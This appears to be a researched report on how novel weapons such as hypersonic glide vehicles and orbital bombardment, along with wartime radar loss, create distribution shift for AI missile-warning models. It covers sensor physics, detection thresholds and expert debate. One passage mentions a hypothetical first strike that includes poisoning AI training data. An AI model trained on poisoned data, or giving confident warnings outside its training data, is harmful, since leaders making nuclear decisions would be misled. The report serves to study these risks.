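# Novel weapons and wartime sensor loss as distribution shift for AI missile-warning systems

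## How missile warning works and what distribution shift means

A missile early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars, software and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to national leaders. Software has always done part of this work. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command and control, Hays (2026) traces the automation to the air-defence computers of the 1950s, and to satellites that by the 1970s could pick out a missile's exhaust from background clutter by its infrared signature. Those programs followed rules that engineers had written, whereas machine-learning software learns its rules from examples. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), all nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in bringing advanced AI into their armed forces.

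Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a missile-warning model has to learn from test flights, space launches, peacetime sensor logs and simulation. A real attack might involve weapons that no sensor has recorded, and it might well begin with strikes on the sensors. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and it is a familiar cause of failure in ordinary machine learning. Whether more capable and more general AI would be less affected by it in a nuclear crisis is an open question. No one has observed an AI during a nuclear attack, so the evidence has to come from the physics of the sensors, wars and past false alarms, statistical theory, and experiments on models doing other jobs.

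### The warning chain

The example here is the American system and a missile launched from a Russian silo over the Arctic. The missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States. All times here are approximate and vary with the missile and its route.

The rocket motor burns for three to five minutes. An infrared satellite about 36,000 kilometres up can detect its hot plume within the first minute or two, once the missile has climbed above any cloud. The main American satellites for this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which Hays expects to provide the first indication of a ballistic missile attack.

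Ground stations receive the raw detections. Within seconds, software there discards sunlit cloud, wildfires and other warm clutter, joins successive detections into a track, and estimates where the object came from, where it is heading and what kind of missile it might be. An alert then reaches the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado. Analysts there have a few minutes to confirm and authenticate the warning and, if they judge it reliable, pass it to the leadership (Rautenbach, 2022, *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*). At the same time, they try to work out the type of attack, the number of missiles and the likely impact points.

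At this stage the crew has only satellite data. The motor has probably stopped, and the warhead is coasting through space. About ten minutes after launch, it rises above the horizon of one of the large northern radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it measures position and speed directly and can track the warhead without an exhaust plume. The crew can now check the satellite track against the radar track and revise its assessment.

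National leaders join through a series of conference calls, according to Hays. In the early calls, participants assess the warning data. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, they coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, then oversee the transmission of any orders in a final round of calls. The calls link the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Hays puts the total warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. If the radar confirms the attack at minute ten, about twenty minutes remain to brief the president, wait for a decision, authenticate the order and send it to the launch crews.

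The importance of the warning depends on how a president plans to respond to it, which the US government keeps deliberately vague. Hays lists three possibilities: launching once the warning is unambiguous, waiting for the first detonations, or riding out the whole attack. Under the first, the president's only evidence of an attack would be the sensor data and the crew's interpretation of it.

### Two kinds of sensor and two kinds of error

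A crew can report an attack that isn't happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack). With a single sensor, lowering the rate of one error raises the rate of the other. A more sensitive threshold, for example, detects fainter missile plumes but also triggers on more sunlit clouds.

Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming an attack with two sensor types that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, so that they make different mistakes. Sunlight reflecting off high cloud can look like a missile plume to an infrared detector, but it won't return a radar echo that moves like a warhead. Hays describes dual phenomenology as a requirement of the American system.

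Some invented numbers show how much a second sensor helps. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any peacetime night is one in a million, and that the infrared software never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm one night in a thousand. A million nights would then bring one attack and about a thousand false alarms, so an infrared alarm alone would be genuine about one time in a thousand. If a radar has the same error rates, and its false alarms have unrelated causes, both sensors will raise false alarms on the same night about once in a million nights. That is as often as a real attack, so a double alarm will be genuine about half the time.

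Requiring both sensors to detect an attack raises the risk of missing one. If the sensors independently miss real attacks with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, the combined system misses with probability *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂. For example, if each sensor misses one attack in a hundred, the combined system misses almost two in a hundred.

This arithmetic assumes that the sensors fail independently, but software can undo that independence. If a single model combines both data streams into one threat score, a flaw in the model affects the reading of both sensors, and the crew may no longer be able to tell whether it has two independent confirmations or one. Hays makes the related point that fusion software should preserve the corroboration from independent sensors while filtering out decoys and false alarms. The rule also assumes that both sensors are working, which may not be true in a war.

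### What shifts in a distribution shift

Let *X* stand for everything the sensors report and *Y* for what is really happening: an attack, a test flight, a satellite launch, nothing at all. The joint probability of a given sensor picture and a given event splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) is how often each sensor picture occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each event given that picture, which is what the crew wants to know. A machine-learning model estimates P(Y|X) from past examples. The range and frequency of cases in those examples, called the training distribution, determine where data support the estimate. When a sensor picture is unlike anything in the training data, it is called an out-of-distribution input. The model will still produce a number for it, but that number is an extrapolation and may look no different from a well-founded estimate.

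In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. This could happen if a country fielded a missile with a new type of motor. The plume would brighten and fade on a different schedule and the missile would accelerate differently, but an analyst with full information would still identify it as a missile. The model's training data, however, would contain no examples from this region of *X*. The likely direction of the error depends on the design. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles to judge whether a warning is credible. A new missile's signature would not be among the known ones. Unless the designers allow for that, the poor match will count against the warning and make the system more likely to miss an attack.

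A familiar missile on an unfamiliar route has the same effect, and a country's own modernisation can too. The United States is adding many smaller satellites in several orbits, and Hays asks how commanders should weigh their lower-quality data, given that they lack the nuclear certification of the older satellites. A model trained on data from the old satellites is subject to covariate shift as soon as the new ones come into service.

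Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a missile track that once meant a nuclear warhead could come to mean a conventional one, even though every sensor reading is the same. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out that states have largely kept intercontinental-range missiles separate from conventional weapons to avoid confusion over what an incoming missile carries. New fast-strike weapons are eroding that separation.

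A crisis can produce the same effect with no new weapon at all. In the invented example above, an infrared alarm was genuine one time in a thousand. Let a crisis raise the nightly chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, leave the sensors exactly as they were, and the same alarm is now genuine about half the time. Statisticians usually give this case a name of its own, label shift, because only the frequency of the events has moved. For the crew it comes to the same thing. A model that absorbed peacetime frequencies would go on treating the alarm as almost certainly false. (It could just as easily err the other way if its designers filled the training set with simulated attacks.)

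Missing inputs are harder to fit into the formula because part of *X* is gone. With *M* as the record of which sensors are reporting, the crew needs P(Y | X_observed, M), the probability of an attack given the surviving data and the pattern of gaps. If sensors dropped out only by chance, *M* would carry no information about *Y* and a model could safely ignore it. But in war, a radar may go silent because a missile has hit it, so its silence is evidence of an attack. This is called informative missingness.

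A radar's failure to detect anything is evidence against an attack only if the radar was working and searching the right patch of sky. If it could not search, the reason may itself be evidence of an attack. A program that fills in the missing readings with zeros or an average value makes these two cases look the same. Agahi mentions another attractive use of AI, spotting unusual sensor readings that indicate a malfunction, and the history of false alarms from faulty equipment supports it. But a fault detector trained on peacetime logs, in which strange readings nearly always meant broken equipment, would tend to dismiss the first signs of jamming or damage as ordinary faults too.

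These shifts can occur together, and some can occur before any launch. Hays describes a hypothetical first strike that begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data. Then, still before any launch, the satellites register ambiguous heat signatures and the radar in Alaska picks up raised reflections over the Arctic.

### Narrow and general-purpose models

A narrow model is trained for a single task. Agahi gives the example of software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether a track is likely to be a missile. Such a model learns only from tracks and their labels. If those tracks include no weapon that glides and turns in the upper atmosphere, nothing else in its training can make up for the gap.

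General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are trained on very broad data and can do many tasks, including ones their developers did not build them for. SIPRI, which also calls them foundation models, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, images or other material. Developers can then fine-tune it for a speciality with far less data.

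General-purpose models are attractive for missile warning because they may have learned orbital mechanics, the published history of missile tests and the fact that attackers target radars first, none of which a track classifier has learned. But most military infrared recordings are secret, so a commercial model has presumably been trained on very few of them. Its training distribution, though broad, may therefore contain almost nothing like the infrared data used in missile warning. SIPRI notes a suggestion that developers could extend such models with classified nuclear data, and warns that limited access to the data, even among officials, would make the results harder to scrutinise.

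SIPRI reports that military AI still tends to use traditional machine learning with modest computing needs, and that some experts expect nuclear states to stay with rule-based programs because a failure would be so serious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) presents the conclusions of a workshop of about thirty specialists, held in Washington in February 2025. They concluded that the United States uses rule-based AI to fuse early-warning data and is probably exploring machine learning. They were unsure whether it is considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

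### What analysts and officials expect

These writers and officials offer expert judgement based on interviews, workshops and the record of AI failures in other fields. Their judgement is not a measurement of how a warning model performs against an unfamiliar missile.

Rautenbach gives the fullest version of the pessimistic case. He treats brittleness, the tendency of a capable program to fail after a small change in its input, as another name for distribution shift, and quotes a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on "silent and unpredictable bad decisions". Older ballistic missiles have left extensive launch records, he writes, but training data for newer, less tested ones has to be simulated, and simulations are always imperfect. Real data that differs even slightly from the simulation might throw the model off "with or without anyone noticing". The model could also be highly confident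 in a wrong answer, as when a dog classifier labels a picture of a cat a corgi with 99 per cent certainty.

The mechanism is sound, but the evidence is old and comes from fields far from missile warning. Rautenbach's cases include a program for Atari games that failed when students added one or two random pixels to the screen, and image classifiers that failed when someone rotated the objects. He wrote in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. His paper predates current models, but experiments can test whether they share these weaknesses.

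SIPRI is often cited for the claim that AI lacks nuclear training data, but its 2024 paper makes that claim about decision support in command and control, meaning advice to commanders. It says the scarcity of real nuclear crises raises the risk of errors when states use AI for this purpose. The claim is not about recognizing missiles from sensor data, for which test launches supply at least some real examples. The same paper says the Pentagon hopes AI will help it track hypersonic missiles. Another SIPRI paper, from June 2025, lists brittleness among the limits of military AI in non-nuclear roles. This is relevant to missile warning because the paper also notes that American warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks.

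Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, judges current AI too unreliable for critical military operations because of its "vulnerability to rapid failures". In missile warning, she expects models to mistake harmless signals for missiles or fail to detect real ones. Her argument rests on general properties of deep learning, chiefly hallucination (confident output without support in the training data) and opacity, so it would apply to a familiar missile as much as to a new one. She sees the most benefit in using AI for narrow functions with built-in redundancy and oversight, which is roughly how dual phenomenology already works.

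AI in missile warning also has serious backers. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 senior experts in nuclear security and technology, and "improved warning confidence" was one of the three opportunities that came up most often. The argument is that more sensors and better data fusion would reduce false warnings and leave leaders less uncertain in a crisis. Shaw and colleagues say their report presents a range of answers and no consensus. They also accept the pessimists' premise that developers would need synthetic data because large-scale nuclear use has never happened, and one interviewee urged great care in validating that data.

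In a separate chapter on risks, the report states that hypersonic missiles, suborbital bombardment or drones could change the warning signatures of an attack on nuclear forces. This makes the problem with synthetic data worse, because the data would have to include signatures that nobody has yet measured. To guard against model error, the report proposes a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models vote. The rule applies dual phenomenology to software and needs the same independence, because five models trained on the same simulations could easily make the same mistake.

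Hays differs most from Rautenbach, expecting AI to help with both novel weapons and sensor loss, where Rautenbach expects it to fail. He describes a future network in which AI would shift tracking duties among radars, ships and satellites, maintain coverage despite attack, deception or degraded communications, and reduce false alarms. He names hypersonic glide vehicles among the targets. These are weapons that a rocket boosts and that then manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. But Hays is describing what planners envision, and he offers no test results. Elsewhere in the study he warns about opaque algorithms and manipulated data.

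Military leaders have mostly given assurances about human control. Hays quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that a human would stay in the loop for every action critical to a president's nuclear decision. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Richard Correll, also said AI will not replace humans in key decisions. Correll added that space sensors and intelligence must be fused to detect threats better, and that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported similar enthusiasm among the officers building Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

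Under these promises a human decides, but the information that person receives may still be wrong. Someone who sees only a model's threat score has little way to notice that the model is extrapolating. Shaw and colleagues started from the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if technology undermines the information the human relies on.

Specialists disagree about how risky it is to use AI in early warning. Participants in the Washington workshop of February 2025 counted it among the low-stakes uses, at least for rule-based data fusion. They also concluded that AI is most dangerous where stakes are high, real data is scarce and human oversight is difficult, and nuclear attack warning largely fits that description. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a larger meeting held a year later. Participants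 there gave AI fusion of early-warning data as an example of a use that might raise the risk of accidental error, whereas they thought AI could help with intelligence and surveillance. The two groups may have reached different conclusions because they meant different things by AI.

A more ambitious hope is that broader capability will itself reduce brittleness, so that a model that has learned enough about the world will cope with a missile it has never encountered. Saltini and SIPRI both make claims that could support this hope. Saltini credits large language models with an exceptional ability to generalise across diverse tasks and to improve with more data and computing power, and finds it conceivable that some present limitations will be resolved while new risks appear. SIPRI says that the output of such models improves predictably as they grow. Neither claims that this improvement would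 extend to infrared tracks of an unknown weapon or to a sensor network that has lost half its radars.

Rautenbach argues that improving the technology is an unsatisfactory remedy, because no system will ever be perfect and no testing programme can cover every situation a complex system might meet. That is a good reason not to rely on better models alone, but a model that is far from perfect can still fail less often on unfamiliar data than the one it replaces.

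## What infrared satellites and radars record of glide vehicles and orbital bombardment

Rautenbach expects AI to fail on new missiles, while Hays expects it to help. Who is right depends partly on how different a new missile looks to the sensors. Published physics gives a fairly detailed answer for two weapons, the hypersonic glide vehicle and the fractional orbital weapon. The latter enters low orbit, then brakes and comes down before completing a full circuit. The table compares both with an ordinary ballistic missile on an intercontinental flight.

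| Phase and sensor | Ballistic missile | Glide vehicle | Fractional orbital weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, infrared satellite | Bright plume for several minutes | Same kind of plume | Same kind of plume, up to orbital speed |
| Boost, distant ground radar | Nothing, below the horizon | Nothing, below the horizon | Nothing, below the horizon |
| Middle, infrared satellite | Very little: a cold warhead in space | A hot object moving through the upper atmosphere | Very little: a cold object in orbit |
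| Middle, ground radar | A long track, high above the Earth | Nothing until the glider is within several hundred kilometres | A short track, if the orbit passes near a radar |
| Descent, infrared satellite | Brief glow on re-entry | A glow that fades as the glider slows | Short braking burn, then brief glow |
| Descent, ground radar | Fast fall towards a predictable point | Slower dive, seen late | Fast fall, predictable only after braking |

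### Boost

All three weapons launch on a large rocket, whose plume is the brightest signal of the flight. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider on a Minotaur IV, a rocket derived from the Peacekeeper intercontinental missile, and concluded that existing satellites would readily detect the launch. Even the older American warning satellites of the Defense Support Program routinely detected Iraqi Scuds, which are far smaller, in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The orbital weapon has the same kind of booster. According to Next Spaceflight's *R-36 Orb*, the Soviet version differed from the ordinary R-36 missile mainly in its re-entry vehicle, which carried an engine for leaving orbit. A model trained on ordinary launches should therefore still detect these weapons taking off.

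The system's conclusions from the plume are less reliable. A model trained to tell missile tests from satellite launches could use the rocket's final speed, since a satellite needs about 7.8 kilometres per second to stay in low orbit and a ballistic missile stops short of that. This rule would almost never fail in peacetime data. An orbital weapon would cause concept shift, because it reaches orbital speed but is still an attack.

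The predicted impact point also becomes unreliable. A ballistic missile's position and velocity when its motor cuts out largely determine where the warhead will land, because only gravity acts on the warhead until it re-enters the atmosphere. The glider in Tracy and Wright's simulation re-enters early, pulls up and begins to glide about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site. A ballistic calculation would put the impact somewhere in that region, but in one of their examples the target is 5,000 kilometres further on. The calculation gives no impact point for a weapon in orbit, because the orbit doesn't meet the ground. Software that ranks tracked objects by whether they will land on North America could rank both weapons too low.

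### Middle of the flight and descent

After the rocket motor stops, a ballistic warhead coasts through space at less than about 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, so it is hard to detect with a satellite designed to spot rocket plumes. But it climbs high enough for radar to detect it from thousands of kilometres away. *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), a Defense Intelligence Agency chart of weapons that could reach the United States, puts a glide vehicle's altitude during the glide at 15 to 50 kilometres. At that height, the air heats the vehicle's skin to well over 1,000 kelvin, so an infrared satellite can track it, but the curve of the Earth hides it from distant radars.

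This disrupts the usual timing of dual phenomenology. In the Arctic example, radar confirmed the satellite's alarm about ten minutes after launch. With a glider, confirmation might come only a few minutes before impact. A model that learned from past ballistic flights to expect a radar track by minute ten would treat its absence as evidence of a false alarm, even though the radar was working perfectly. Engineers can prevent this particular error by giving the software the radar's coverage at each altitude.

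Long-range ballistic missiles already fly as fast as gliders. In Tracy and Wright's comparison, which used the same booster for each, the glider arrived slightly sooner than a missile on a normal high arc but later than one on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path that existing missiles could also fly. Gliders differ in how their speed and height change over time. A ballistic warhead slows as it climbs and speeds up as it falls, whereas drag slows a glider throughout its glide. A glider that begins at 6 kilometres per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres.

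The glider also sinks as it slows, in a regular way. To stay level it needs enough lift to make up the part of its weight that its motion around the curved Earth does not offset:

(L/D) ρv² / 2β + v² / (R + h) = g

Here *v* is speed, *h* altitude, *R* the Earth's radius, *g* gravity and ρ the density of the air. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and β, the ballistic coefficient, measures how easily the vehicle pushes through air. For a given vehicle and speed, only one air density satisfies the equation, and that fixes the altitude. A glider in level flight therefore stays in a narrow corridor of speed and altitude. A model limited to ballistic arcs would treat such a track as anomalous, but one that included this equation could reasonably flag it as a possible glider.

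The orbital weapon is harder to pick out in mid-flight because it moves like a satellite. It may fly unusually low, and altitude might then be a useful clue, since few satellites stay at 150 kilometres, where thin air soon drags them down. Its track stops resembling a satellite's only when the braking engine fires. That burn is much smaller than a launch and occurs far from any launch site, so a model that has learned to associate plumes with known missile fields may discount it. Afterwards the warhead falls like any other and an ordinary ballistic calculation works again, but only minutes remain before impact.

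Tracy and Wright find that a glider is slower during most or all of its final dive than a warhead arriving from a normal high arc. Software that uses terminal speed to separate nuclear warheads from slower objects, such as aircraft or falling rocket stages, would have to allow for the glider's lower speed.

### The radar horizon

A short calculation shows how late a radar may see these weapons. Draw a line from a radar at sea level, just grazing the horizon, to an object at altitude *h*. With the radius of the Earth it makes a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras gives the length of the line:

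d = √(2Rh + h²)

For an Earth radius of 6,371 kilometres, a ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,200 kilometres comes into a ground radar's view 4,090 kilometres away. An orbital weapon at 150 kilometres comes into view at 1,390 kilometres, and a glider at 50 kilometres comes into view at 800. At 6 kilometres per second, the glider covers that distance in a little over two minutes (133 seconds). The orbital weapon, at 7.8 kilometres per second, covers its 1,390 kilometres in about three minutes.

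These figures are for a radar at the target, but American warning radars are mostly elsewhere. A glider that passed over Greenland on its way to Chicago would still have thousands of kilometres to go, so the crew would have more time. If its route stayed outside the range of every radar, the crew would have no radar warning at all. The calculation also holds speed and height constant. Late in its flight the glider might have slowed to 3.5 kilometres per second and descended to 37 kilometres. It would then come into the radar's view about 690 kilometres away and take more than three minutes to arrive.

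A radar gives less warning if its beam can't point lower than three degrees above the horizontal. The beam would first reach a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres when it is about 530 kilometres away, which leaves a minute and a half, and the radar needs some of that time to establish a track. Atmospheric refraction helps a little by bending the beam over the horizon. Tracy and Wright add that the layer of electrically charged gas around a glider might alter the strength of its echo, so even a radar with a clear view may record an unfamiliar signal.

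### How bright a glider is

Because the radar can't see the glider for most of its flight, detection depends heavily on infrared satellites. Tracy and Wright modelled a 1,000-kilogram glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. They estimated its surface temperature by balancing the heat it gains from the air against the heat it radiates away. They then calculated how much infrared light would reach a satellite overhead, in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power emitted in a given direction.

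They put the detection threshold of the Defense Support Program satellites at about 20 kilowatts per steradian in a narrow band of wavelengths. Little is public about the sensitivity of the newer Space-Based Infrared System, so they used 6 kilowatts per steradian in a wider band, a figure from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical system like it. They estimate that a glider starting at 6 kilometres per second would stay above the older satellites' threshold for 19 minutes, covering about three quarters of its maximum range, and above the newer satellites' threshold for nearly the whole glide.

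Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, simulated the airflow around the same shape in detail and found much weaker infrared emission. They argue that the glider would fly with its nose about 14 degrees up, which shelters the upper surface, the side facing a satellite, from the oncoming air. They also argue that the earlier heating formula, which rests on two Space Shuttle cases, overestimates temperatures. At 6 kilometres per second, they calculate 22.1 kilowatts per steradian in the wide band and 2.95 in the narrow band, compared with Tracy and Wright's figures of about 370 and 43. At the lower intensities, the older satellites would miss the glider during its glide, but the newer ones would still detect it.

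Tracy and Wright (2023), replying in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, accept the new aerodynamic data as a significant improvement. The two models agree to within 30 per cent when the airflow is smooth and the nose is level. But Tracy and Wright also cite another detailed simulation of the same vehicle, by Qinglin Niu and colleagues in 2019, which gives about 100 kilowatts per steradian at 5.4 kilometres per second. Candler and Leyva get about 18 at the same speed, but they assumed a somewhat higher altitude, where the air is thinner. That explains only part of the gap, and nobody has explained the rest.

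The dispute matters little for early warning, because both sides expect the current satellites to see a fast glider, but it matters a lot for generating training data. A simulator based on the 2020 paper would make gliders about 17 times as bright in the wide band as one based on the 2022 critique. Rautenbach objects that simulated launches are always imperfect, and this factor of 17 is an estimate of how imperfect. The armed forces probably know more than these researchers, since Russia and China have flown many gliders in tests and American satellites have presumably recorded some of them. Those recordings are secret, and so is the amount of glide-phase data in any warning model's training set.

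Brightness will also vary between designs. Wright and Tracy (2023) note in *Hypersonic Weapons* that slower gliders heat up less and so are dimmer. The United States is concentrating on gliders that fly below about Mach 12 over a couple of thousand kilometres at most, so recordings of its own tests may poorly predict how bright the faster gliders in an intercontinental attack would be.

A glide vehicle mostly produces familiar signals in a new combination. Its boost looks like that of an ordinary missile, and its dive resembles the final descent of a manoeuvring warhead, which the United States has tested. Records of ballistic missiles don't include the long, hot glide in between. The nearest precedent for that phase is perhaps the Space Shuttle's re-entry.

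### Orbital weapons and the size of the record

The orbital weapon produces only familiar signals, since it launches and orbits like a satellite and then falls like a warhead. This combination makes it hard to identify, because for most of the flight each signal suggests a harmless satellite.

Orbital bombardment is also an old idea. The Federation of American Scientists describes nine Soviet test launches between January and October 1967, after two failures the year before. Each entered a near-polar orbit and came down over Soviet territory before completing one circuit. American early-warning radars faced north, and Air Power Australia's *Sov FOBS Program* explains that the Soviet system was meant to exploit the lack of coverage to the south. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* counts 18 silos and dates the first operational unit to August 1969. The missiles stayed in service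 until 1983, according to Space Launch Schedule, although by then American infrared satellites had removed the element of surprise. The satellites detected the boost plume, which looks much the same whichever way the missile is heading.

That history is reassuring about detection but nearly useless as training data. The 1967 flights took place before the first Defense Support Program satellite was in orbit. The best-known recent flight is China's 2021 test. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the weapon travelled nearly 25,000 miles, about the circumference of the Earth, before re-entering and hitting a target on the surface. The payload was a glide vehicle, so the flight combined an orbital approach with a hot glide at the end. Engineers can learn what to look for from one such flight, but they need far more examples to train a classifier.

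The number of these weapons will probably grow. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency counted no orbital weapons in service and projected that China would have 60 and Russia fewer than 12 by 2035. It estimated that China had 600 hypersonic weapons and Russia 200 to 300, and projected 4,000 and 1,000 by the same year. These totals overstate the number of gliders because they include aeroballistic missiles, which mix a ballistic path with aerodynamic manoeuvres. In 2026 the agency's director told Congress that both countries were aggressively pursuing gliders, but gave no new count of orbital weapons (Adams, 2026, *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency Lt. Gen. James Adams*).

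The chart predates some developments, however. Davis told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that the DF-5C missile China unveiled in September 2025 may be capable of orbital bombardment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes Russian work on upgraded orbital weapons. General Gregory Guillot, commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, discussed both countries in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026). He said that orbital trajectories "complicate actionable warning", and that Russia hopes to send its Sarmat missile around the older radars by a southern route.

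The Defense Intelligence Agency expects traditional ballistic missiles to remain the main threat. China's 60 orbital weapons would be part of a force of about 700 intercontinental missiles, so most tracks in a large attack would resemble a model's training data. But according to FAS, American planners in the 1960s expected Soviet orbital missiles to arrive ahead of the main attack and hit bomber bases before the aircraft could take off. If that is still the plan for orbital weapons, the first tracks the model had to classify would be those least like its training data.

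### Where it is going and what it carries

A crew that has correctly identified a glider still may not know its target or what kind of warhead it carries. The physicist James Acton, whose analysis of the HTV-2 test flights supplied several of the numbers in the glider models, has treated these as separate dangers. A state might think it is under attack when the weapon is heading for a neighbour, or mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

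The area a glide vehicle could hit shrinks as it flies. Early in the glide, the vehicle can turn far to either side, so an accurate prediction has to cover a very large area. Turning reduces its speed and range, and drag shrinks the area further every minute. Tracy and Wright calculate that by the time the glider is too dim for the newer satellites to detect, it could reach at most 400 kilometres ahead and 200 to the side, a region about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radars could then take over near the target. Learned trajectory predictors may narrow the area sooner, but a model that reports a single impact point early in the glide is overconfident, because the impact point can't be known at that stage.

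An orbital weapon's target is ambiguous for a different reason. The weapon's path is easy to predict, but it crosses many countries, and the weapon could come down almost anywhere along it. Better tracking won't reveal where the attacker intends to fire the braking engine.

Some ballistic missiles may become less predictable too. In a 2026 statement to Congress on missile defence, Lieutenant General Collins said that "we must assume all threat missiles can maneuver throughout all phases of flight" and that he expected "diverse unanticipated missile threats". The assumption overstates what today's arsenals can do, since Tracy and Wright note that currently deployed long-range ballistic missiles are not designed to manoeuvre during re-entry. It is still a sensible assumption for someone designing a model, and Russia's altered Iskander missile is a short-range example of the problem.

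Better tracking does not reduce uncertainty about whether a missile's warhead is nuclear or conventional, because infrared sensors and radars measure heat, position and movement, and the two types can match in all of these. China's DF-27 missile, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, might carry any of several payloads on the same booster. Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, quotes a Pentagon report that lists conventional payloads for land targets and for ships, a nuclear payload and possibly a glider.

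Intercontinental missiles and conventional warheads are no longer as separate as Shaw and colleagues described. In March 2026, Guillot said that China had begun to field a conventionally armed intercontinental missile with a glider that can reach Alaska. Russia's Avangard glider, also in service on intercontinental missiles, is nuclear. A model trained when every intercontinental missile was presumed nuclear would now be wrong about some Chinese launches, even if it tracked them accurately. To correct it, developers would have to supply information from outside the sensor data, such as which unit operates the launch site and what it is believed to store there. This information might also be out of date by the time of a crisis.

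### Satellites built to track gliders

The American response is to put more sensors closer to the targets. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a glider looks about 1,300 times brighter from 1,000 kilometres away than from 36,000. But a low satellite covers a much smaller part of the Earth and soon passes out of range, so following one glider across an ocean takes many satellites, each passing the track to the next.

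The Pentagon launched six missile-tracking satellites in February 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability*). That June, Missile Defense Agency satellites tracked their first hypersonic flight, the maiden flight of the agency's own Hypersonic Testbed (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*). The test showed that the sensors could follow such an object, but it couldn't show that software trained on an American test vehicle would recognise a Chinese or Russian glider.

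In July 2026 the Space Development Agency, the Pentagon office that buys these satellites, ordered 36 more for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). The new satellites are for missile warning, tracking and defence, according to Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats* (2026), and will add no coverage until they are in orbit.

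The 21 satellites launched on 16 July 2026 relay data and do not track missiles, although the headline of Scully (2026), *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military's New Missile Warning/Tracking System*, presents the launch as a delivery for missile warning. The launch ended a pause in deliveries. Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) counts 63 relay satellites in orbit, half the planned number, and reports that the laser links meant to connect them were still unproven. A track split among many satellites is useful only if the pieces reach the same place in time. If a link fails, the model receives a track with a gap, even though every sensor is working.

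Wright and Tracy question whether the United States needs the new trackers to defend against shorter-range gliders. They argue that ground and ship radars should detect those gliders in time to launch interceptors, so improving the interceptors should come first. Their argument concerns shooting down gliders near a defended ship or base. It is weaker for intercontinental warning, which aims to track the glider long before any radar can detect it.

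The new low-orbit satellites would record gliders in the middle of their flight, giving machine-learning models data they now lack, but in an unfamiliar form. A satellite over the equator watches from a nearly fixed position, whereas a low satellite sees the same glider from a changing angle. The glider's brightness depends on that angle, so it can appear to brighten or fade without changing speed. Until the new satellites have recorded many flights, developers will also have to simulate this effect, using brightness models whose estimates still differ severalfold.

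## Destroyed radars, jamming and attacks on satellites

Gliders and orbital weapons change the signals that reach a warning system's sensors, and war can also disable the sensors themselves. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) described this as apparently the first attack of its kind. In 2026 Iran damaged a large American-built warning radar in Qatar, along with several smaller missile-defence radars. No nuclear attack accompanied any of these strikes. They are examples of radar loss in conventional war, which a warning model would have to distinguish from the opening of a nuclear war.

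### Armavir and Orsk

The Armavir station, east of Crimea, has two large Voronezh-DM radars. RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024) puts their range at about 6,000 kilometres and lists the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf among the areas they cover. According to The War Zone, Russian authorities said in 2013 that the station had detected an apparent ballistic missile launch into the Mediterranean.

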